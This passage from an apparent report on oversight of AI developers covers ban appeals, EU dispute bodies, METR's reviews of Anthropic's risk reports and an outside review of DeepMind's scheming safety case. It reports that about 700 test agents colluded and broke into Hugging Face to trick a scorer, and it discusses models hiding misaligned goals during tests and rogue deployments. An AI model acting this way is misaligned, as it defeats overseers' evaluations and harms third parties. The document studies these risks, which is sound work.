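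Even with perfect rules, the authority would have very few members. FINRA can draw its industry panellists from thousands of firms, most of which have no stake in what happens to a particular broker. If the planned authority had only its three founders and brought a case against OpenAI, the two industry seats would go to Anthropic and Google. Both would gain from delaying a rival's model, but they would also know that OpenAI might judge them in a later case. Academics and retired engineers could take the seats instead, although the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the relevant expertise has become concentrated in private companies.

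Expulsion would also be an awkward punishment. FINRA loses little income when it expels one brokerage, but an authority funded equally by three developers would lose a third of its income. The expelled developer could also keep releasing models unless the law required membership.

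## Appeals against account bans by AI developers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals from users whose accounts it had banned. Banned chatbot users normally appeal to the company that banned them, whereas a stockbroker barred by FINRA can appeal to a public regulator and then to a court of appeal. The European Union has certified outside bodies to review bans by social media companies, but these bodies probably can't hear most disputes about chatbots.

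### How the companies handle appeals

OpenAI's help article on deactivated accounts lists possible grounds for a ban, including breaking its usage policies, sharing an account improperly, ignoring warnings and failing to verify identity or age. Suppose OpenAI bans a user who says he wrote malware only to test his employer's defences. He should receive an email with a link to an appeal form, where he can explain his work. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline.

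In its report to European users for 2024, OpenAI said that software tracks violations and sends warnings, while trained staff typically review the individual violations that may lead to a ban. A human also reviews the appeal, but OpenAI didn't promise in the report that this person would have had no part in the original decision.

At Anthropic, a banned user has to log in with the banned account to find the appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account in an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. Its Safeguards team, which also designs the systems for detecting violations, investigates the appeal. Anthropic sets no deadline either. Banned users can usually download their data, including conversations that may be their best evidence, but Anthropic may restrict the download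 depending on what it thinks they did.

People normally use Gemini, Google's chatbot, through an ordinary Google account. Users who lose the whole account can also lose their email and stored files, and they appeal to Google.

Users complain most about not being given reasons for a ban. In a forum post, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed an account in March 2026 without naming the rule involved. According to the post, the company rejected the appeal within 24 hours and refused to consider another. The post gives only the developer's account of events, and OpenAI may have had good grounds that it didn't share.

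In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked why OpenAI was rejecting appeals after a bug had reportedly closed some accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had caused incorrect deactivations and told affected users to contact support. If the complaints were accurate, OpenAI had upheld bans caused by a bug.

A developer has a reason to keep some details of a ban secret, because a criminal who is told exactly which message triggered it can learn what to avoid next time. But the developer could name the rule and describe the conduct without explaining how its detection software works. A security tester accused of writing malware would then know to send his employment contract and written permission for the test.

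### What the reversal rate shows

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Anthropic therefore reversed about 10.6% of appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans.

The success rate of appeals to Anthropic used to be much lower. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, or about 4.2%. A year later the rate was about 3.3%, based on figures that the campaign group No AI Lockout quotes from Anthropic. In the following six months, the number of bans rose nearly eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled.

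Anthropic might have introduced a less accurate detection system, or its reviewers might have become better at spotting mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. The total includes bans for being in an unsupported country, and users can prove where they live more easily than they can prove good intentions. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

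OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page prominently features government requests and child-safety reports, while the company publishes data on European users' complaints in separate files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that the company files some warnings under "suspension" and can count several actions on one piece of content. Its suspension figures are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's ban figures.

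Even a perfectly reported reversal rate would be a poor measure of how accurately a developer bans accounts, because the users who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. For example, a developer might ban 100,000 accounts, 2,000 of them by mistake, and receive 3,500 appeals, all of which it decides correctly. If half of the wrongly banned users appeal, it reverses 1,000 bans, or 29% of those appealed. If only 100 of them appeal, because the rest have switched to a competitor, it reverses 2.9%, even though it made the same number of mistakes.

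A low rate of successful appeals could mean that reviewers reject almost every appeal without reading it, but it doesn't prove that they are unfair. A spammer with thousands of accounts can appeal every ban, and a fair reviewer would reject all of those appeals.

An outside reviewer could learn more by examining a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If 2% of a sample of Anthropic's recent bans were wrong, that would imply about 228,000 mistaken bans in six months, more than five times the number it reversed. The true figure could be much lower, but a reviewer can't determine that from appeals alone.

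### Researchers who break the rules on purpose

A developer can correctly detect a dangerous request and still be wrong to ban the user, who may be a safety researcher. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the question looks the same as a criminal's.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They argued that fear of losing access leads researchers to choose safer topics, delay publication or share their findings only with friends. Their evidence for these effects came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But researchers have an obvious incentive to avoid suspension, because they can't finish studying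 a model after losing access to it.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers offer researchers two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action over good-faith work that followed rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, either by letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

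In this kind of appeals system, a researcher registers a study before starting it. When the developer's software flags an account, staff check it against the register. If they suspend the researcher anyway, an independent reviewer hears the appeal under published criteria and by a fixed deadline.

Registering research in advance makes the reviewer's job much easier. A criminal can't invent a research project after the developer catches him, and the reviewer can compare the flagged conversations with the registered plan. If a researcher registered a study of phishing emails and then asked for help breaking into a particular hospital, the reviewer can see that he went beyond the plan without guessing at his motives.

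Criminals could register too, so somebody has to vet the applicants. Universities could do this for their own staff, but skilled independent researchers might have nobody to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues similarly objected that developers' existing access programmes favoured people with connections to the companies.

The appeal instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for banned users still don't mention a research register, an independent reviewer or a deadline, which are the main features of this system. A researcher can use the same form as everyone else to explain that the violations were part of a study, but the company decides whether that excuses the violations.

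### Europe's outside reviewers

Since 2024, social media users in the European Union have also been able to take a dispute with an online platform to a certified private body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years, after checking that it is independent, has relevant expertise and doesn't pay its members according to the outcome. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine such bodies in spring 2026, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026) announced another in June.

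Users pay little or nothing. If a user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Since users choose the body and platforms pay for it, a body might attract more cases by often siding with users. The law limits this incentive by barring the body from charging platforms more than its costs.

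The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* from CTU, the Czech telecoms regulator. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith, and users can still go to court.

Outcomes at Appeals Centre Europe, the busiest body for which detailed figures are available, depend heavily on the platforms' cooperation. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in the year to March 2026. It made over 10,200 decisions and sided with users in about 88% of them, but most of these were default decisions, which it issued because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

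The centre had the least success with account suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but the centre received the content it needed to decide fewer than 150 of the cases. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok told the centre it had implemented the decision. Where the centre didn't receive the content, most users got a default decision in their favour, which doesn't oblige the platform to restore an account. Many of these users wrote to the centre in frustration, although it does at least accept appeals against bans, which Meta's Oversight Board does not.

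*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports similar differences between platforms at User Rights, a body in Berlin. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. User Rights judged 84.4% of the platforms' decisions unjustified, and 72.1% of those to which it gave a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in presenting the system as useful, but the low figure for Meta does little to make it look useful.

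### Whether a chatbot counts

Article 21 of the DSA applies to online platforms, broadly services that store what users post and make it available to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description very well. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, but as a search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That designation doesn't by itself give banned users a right to outside review.

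Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new DSA duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function from January 2027. These duties include assessing risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers data. It remains unsettled how far the rules apply to the chat function, which doesn't always search the web.

Other parts of ChatGPT look more like a platform, such as OpenAI's public catalogue of GPTs, which are custom chatbots built by users. If OpenAI removes a GPT for breaking its rules, the builder can reasonably argue that Article 21 applies, much as it would to a deleted video. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, this catalogue and the company's developer forum. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" internally and refers to out-of-court disputes, but doesn't specify whether a ban over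 a private chat qualifies.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act.

None of the nine bodies on the Commission's spring list named a chatbot among its specialities. But several have broad remits, and the Hungarian body accepts "all types of disputes". A banned chatbot user could try one of these, and would have the best chance if the ban concerned something he had published. The malware tester, who wrote only to the chatbot, would probably have to rely on the developer's own form or a court.

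### When a developer does too little

A mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 raised the opposite problem. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. Critics accepted the ban but argued that OpenAI should have done more.

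An appeals process for banned users could not have caught OpenAI's failure to call the police, because the attacker had no reason to complain about it and the people in danger didn't know the account existed.

On social media, outsiders can challenge a platform's failure to act, because Article 21 also covers people who reported a post that the platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in more than 2,100 such disputes and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. Many of the disputes came from campaign groups, including digiQ, a Slovak association that reported attacks on Roma and other minorities. The centre can often read a post through a link if the platform doesn't send it, so it could examine about two-thirds of these cases, compared with a tiny fraction of the suspensions.

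That works because the posts are public. Nobody outside OpenAI can come across a stranger's conversation with ChatGPT and report it. Even users who report their own conversations may get no answer. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's form to report harmful replies about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, but it covered the reporting route that OpenAI offers European users.

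Victims and their families can sue after an attack, and a court can order a company to hand over its records. A lawsuit may compensate them and change what the company does next, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. Employees are better placed to act early, because some of them have read the conversation. If any employee disagrees with a decision not to call the police, the developer could let them refer it to an outside reviewer, who would have to answer within a day or two. This works only if at least one person notices the danger and is willing to contradict a manager.

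A regulator or independent panel could also start cases itself by regularly examining a sample of accounts that the developer banned for violent content but didn't report. It would have to read private conversations, so it would need strict confidentiality rules, but it would rarely need to know users' names. Europe's new rules may allow something similar on a small scale. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study broad risks, but not to reopen individual decisions. The rules also wouldn't have covered a user in Canada.

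The panel couldn't simply tell the developer to report every user it banned for violent conversations. If the developer banned 10,000 such users a year and five were planning attacks, reporting them all would give the police 9,995 reports about people who weren't. Many would be novelists, angry teenagers or people in distress, and some might stop confiding in anyone. A stricter threshold for reporting would spare most of them but might miss one of the five. The panel would therefore have to judge both whether the threshold was sensible and whether staff had applied it correctly.

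It would also be fairer to examine these decisions before anyone has been hurt. Reviewers who know that a user went on to kill people will find it hard to read his old messages as the staff did, when he was one of thousands of people writing about violence.

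## Outside reviews of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety arguments

Since 2025, Anthropic has invited some outsiders to criticise its reasoning when it concludes that its own model is safe enough. Outsiders have no right to challenge a developer's conclusion comparable to a banned user's ability to ask for his case to be reconsidered. Anthropic's main reviewer has been METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models.

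In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), written in February, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models. Anthropic worries that AI able to automate research could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that people lose control of it. The company used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands that field best. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research and concluded that the risk was low for the time being.

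Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support the first step of this argument. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. In another, Anthropic took a score below 0.6 to mean that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software built around a model to help it work).

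Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but then Anthropic didn't know the person's answer to the actual question and had counted it as a no.

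The other fifteen answers were weaker evidence than they looked because the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey would help decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It then contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If it had also questioned those who answered "unlikely", some might have changed their minds in the other direction. METR found no sign that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

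Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all sixteen had clearly answered no, up to about one in six of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

For each of the report's main claims, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed the claim, using evidence from any source. It also graded each disagreement by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue cast meaningful doubt on a claim but did not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have overturned it.

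METR also raised significant issues beyond the survey. For example, Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would become dangerous to automate before biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this order was probably right but lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply. It also objected that AI could make progress dangerously fast without automating everything, such as by running all the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the research direction. Anthropic's later rule, in its July 2026 policy, does cover a doubling in the speed of progress.

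METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, because it had evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered. The model had also been in public use for months, with no credible reports of it substantially automating a dangerous field. Without this evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion.

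METR's severity grades depend on whether the report's conclusion still holds, so METR graded no issue as critical even though it found the report's evidence inadequate. It would have graded some of the same issues as critical if it hadn't had outside evidence. Someone who saw only the grade "significant" might think that Anthropic had made a fairly good argument with a few weak points.

The argument from public use was available only after Anthropic had released the model, so a reviewer couldn't use it to clear a model before release, or one that only the developer's staff could use. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about automated research than about, say, cyberattacks, because a company that had automated its research might not want its competitors to know.

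### Nine weeks and two versions

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement to its risk report on 6 March 2026. METR replied with a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then submitted two finished versions on 27 April. It published both on 8 May, nine weeks after starting the review. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

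The original version reviews the report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing survey answer and describing the improvements to the model's scaffolding as "modest", as it had in the survey. The original therefore lists one additional significant issue and one additional minor issue. In the summary published with both versions, METR (2026) recommends using the original. This is sensible because the updated version alone would give less prominence to an error that the review had caught.

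Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either version. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. It removed nothing and didn't use its veto. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared, although they wouldn't have known what was in it.

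Even an unused veto can affect a review, since reviewers know about it while they are writing. METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic remove confidential information but not block a review. Anthropic still had a veto in October, when METR published a short review of another part of Anthropic's next risk report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions at its request.

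Anthropic had also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the same report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code. The model, which Anthropic controls, therefore had more to read than these outside reviewers did.

### Reviewing the risk of sabotage

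Before the May review, METR had twice reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting on its own could help cause a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Opus 4.6. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

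For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests and evidence behind an earlier threshold ruling. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions its own conclusions would depend on. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. The interviews were a good idea, but one interview can't rule out much, especially if the people with the most to complain about don't volunteer.

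Monitoring software and staff read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. This works less well if training has put pressure on what the model writes there. In response to the checklist, Anthropic first said that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

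Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's staff apparently hadn't checked carefully enough until an outsider asked. A checklist also partly solves the problem Meta's Oversight Board had when it didn't know enough about the cross-check programme to ask the right questions. In one item on its list, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be. A developer hiding an alarming test would have to lie in writing rather than stay silent until someone asked about it.

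In 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's own review took about a month from start to publication. METR doesn't mention a checklist or employee interviews in its account of that work.

### What happened to the disagreements

These reviews list METR's objections to Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic's replies appear mostly in METR's summaries, so readers get a fuller account of METR's side.

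Many objections in early versions of the reviews did not appear in later ones. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 and 3, some of them new. METR published these totals but not the earlier draft. In 2026 it published two versions of the sabotage review, one for Anthropic's report of 11 February and another for a revised report of 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, and it listed all eight so that readers could see what had changed.

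The most important remaining objection in March was that models might recognise Anthropic's artificial tests and behave differently in them. METR thought this could have hidden some bad behaviour, and was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to conceal misaligned goals during an assessment. It still agreed with the report's overall conclusion, relying partly, as in May, on the fact that the model had been in public use without a major incident.

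The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of how capable the model might be beyond the survey of 16 staff. At that stage, METR believed all five people Anthropic contacted had changed their answers to no, and it graded Anthropic's description of the survey as a minor issue. In May, it reported that one of them hadn't, and it graded the misleading summary as a significant issue. The reviewers had missed the problem the first time, even though they were already suspicious of Anthropic's follow-up.

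METR dropped or downgraded other objections because of information the public can't see. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Together with details of the other results, this led METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor.

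In another case, METR objected that Anthropic didn't explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained it privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but they can't judge it themselves. Leaving the withdrawn objection on the record is still better than deleting it, because a later reviewer can see the question and ask for the answer.

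### Four tests for a redaction

In both sabotage reviews, METR compared the public report with the full one and described the general nature and extent of Anthropic's redactions. It then checked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were accurate, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

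The 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information that wasn't intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have included "operational security". METR concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although Anthropic could have revealed part of one with little downside.

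The reviewers had pushed for more openness in 2025, when they asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models. Anthropic added to its public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, but readers at least learned that part of the argument depended on it.

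English Wikipedia's arbitrators had no such independent account of what was missing from their file on Fram. But these four tests cover only text that a developer has written into its report and then removed, so a developer could pass them all by leaving awkward material out of the full report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it had revealed in private correspondence. The risk report that METR reviewed in May had no marked redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on, yet it relied heavily on confidential tests and the staff survey.

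### Four developers and no veto

METR had more editorial freedom in its next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report examined the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them.

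METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. The assessment covered each company's use of AI over a particular month, whether or not the company was releasing a model, so it could include systems the public had never seen.

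METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In the May review of Anthropic's research claims, by contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed the entire document.

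Each company could also have protected itself by withdrawing without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public would have received the same report on four companies and would not have known that a fifth, possibly the one with the most to hide, had left.

Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these choices.

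A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That seems right as long as participation is voluntary. METR deserves some credit for explaining the compromises, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them.

### A review of Google DeepMind from the outside

In April 2026, a group without inside access reviewed the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found important gaps in it.

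Google DeepMind had argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these, which would mean that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. A reviewer who agrees that this conclusion follows can still question whether severe harm requires both abilities and whether the tests show that Gemini lacks one.

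The six reviewers had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It otherwise had little contact with them.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

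Some of the gaps made Google DeepMind's claims hard to interpret. The company hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

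They also questioned the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Ordinary controls failed to stop either mistake, although nobody was trying to hide anything. Knight Capital's losses fall well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike case alone is enough to show that Google DeepMind's premise needs a better defence.

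The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability fails it half the time. A failure is 1.9 times as likely from the model that lacks the ability (0.95 ÷ 0.5). A reviewer who started with even odds would now put the chance that the model lacks the ability at about 66%, which offers little reassurance if the possible harm is severe. Several similar tests would add less evidence than they seem to, because a model that fails one for a reason other than lacking the ability may fail the others for the same reason.

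Barrett and colleagues didn't publish numbers like these, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers' standard was arguably strict, because they judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, even though it might have been only a research paper. They also praised it as more explicit than most developers' public arguments, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. A company that published a vaguer argument would have given them less to criticise, and they recognised that their criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all.

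### How to run a review

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers specify which decision a safety case supports, what system and setting it covers, how long it is valid, and what would invalidate it. For example, a developer might state that its case covers one model, used only by its research staff, until the next round of testing. A critic could then object if the company gave the model to its advertising department.

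They also recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, and how serious the harm would be, before reading the developer's analysis. In the case of METR's survey problem, a reviewer who starts with Anthropic's question about entry-level researchers may spend weeks on the wording of the answers, while one who starts with the danger may first ask whether AI could speed up research without replacing those people.

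If a developer must keep evidence confidential, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. This recommendation goes further than METR's four redaction tests because it also applies to material that was never in the report.

Reviewers can also develop "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the system isn't safe enough. One counter-case against Google DeepMind was that tests of a model aren't sufficient without checks on the organisation using it. A developer can answer a specific argument like this more easily than a long list of unrelated doubts.

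The Google DeepMind review took about four person-months of work from six people and covered only one round of criticism. If the reviewers had been in closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the safety case early because of missing information and asked for a better one, instead of reconstructing what the company might have meant. They did not settle whether a review could be quick enough for developers under commercial pressure.

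### Why these reviews are not appeals

A court can send a decision back for a better explanation without ruling that it was wrong, as the D.C. Circuit did in John Saad's case. METR reached a similar view of Anthropic's risk report in May, but it could only publish its criticism and recommend a better survey. It couldn't require Anthropic to repeat the survey or to restrict the model in the meantime. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no power over the company either.

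The reviewers' influence came from persuading the developer or informing the public. This worked fairly well for mistakes that both sides could check, such as the missing survey answer. It works less well when the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what they show. If Anthropic had replied that a survey of 16 people was good enough, METR could have repeated its objection, but no third party could have decided between them. Wikipedia's arbitrators and the SEC can end a dispute because both sides have to accept their rulings, at least for a while.

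Someone affected by a decision can normally start an appeal, but here Anthropic invited METR and supplied the report. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, and thought it should do so next time.

Like other AI developers, Anthropic has no settled procedure to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on how outsiders should assess AI systems, how much these assessments should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. This should help the team find more errors, but it doesn't give them the authority to correct them.

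The following month, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its policy in doubtful cases, so the company would settle any disagreement with METR about what counts as crossing a threshold.

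## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer temporarily with roughly the same access as employees. By the end of November, both companies had signed agreements on what the assessors could see and publish. METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has an agreement with both companies.

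### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

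Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. They published their report on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000 by their estimate.

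The return visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, which favoured agents that attacked and gave little evidence of how many others saw the plan and did not take part. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

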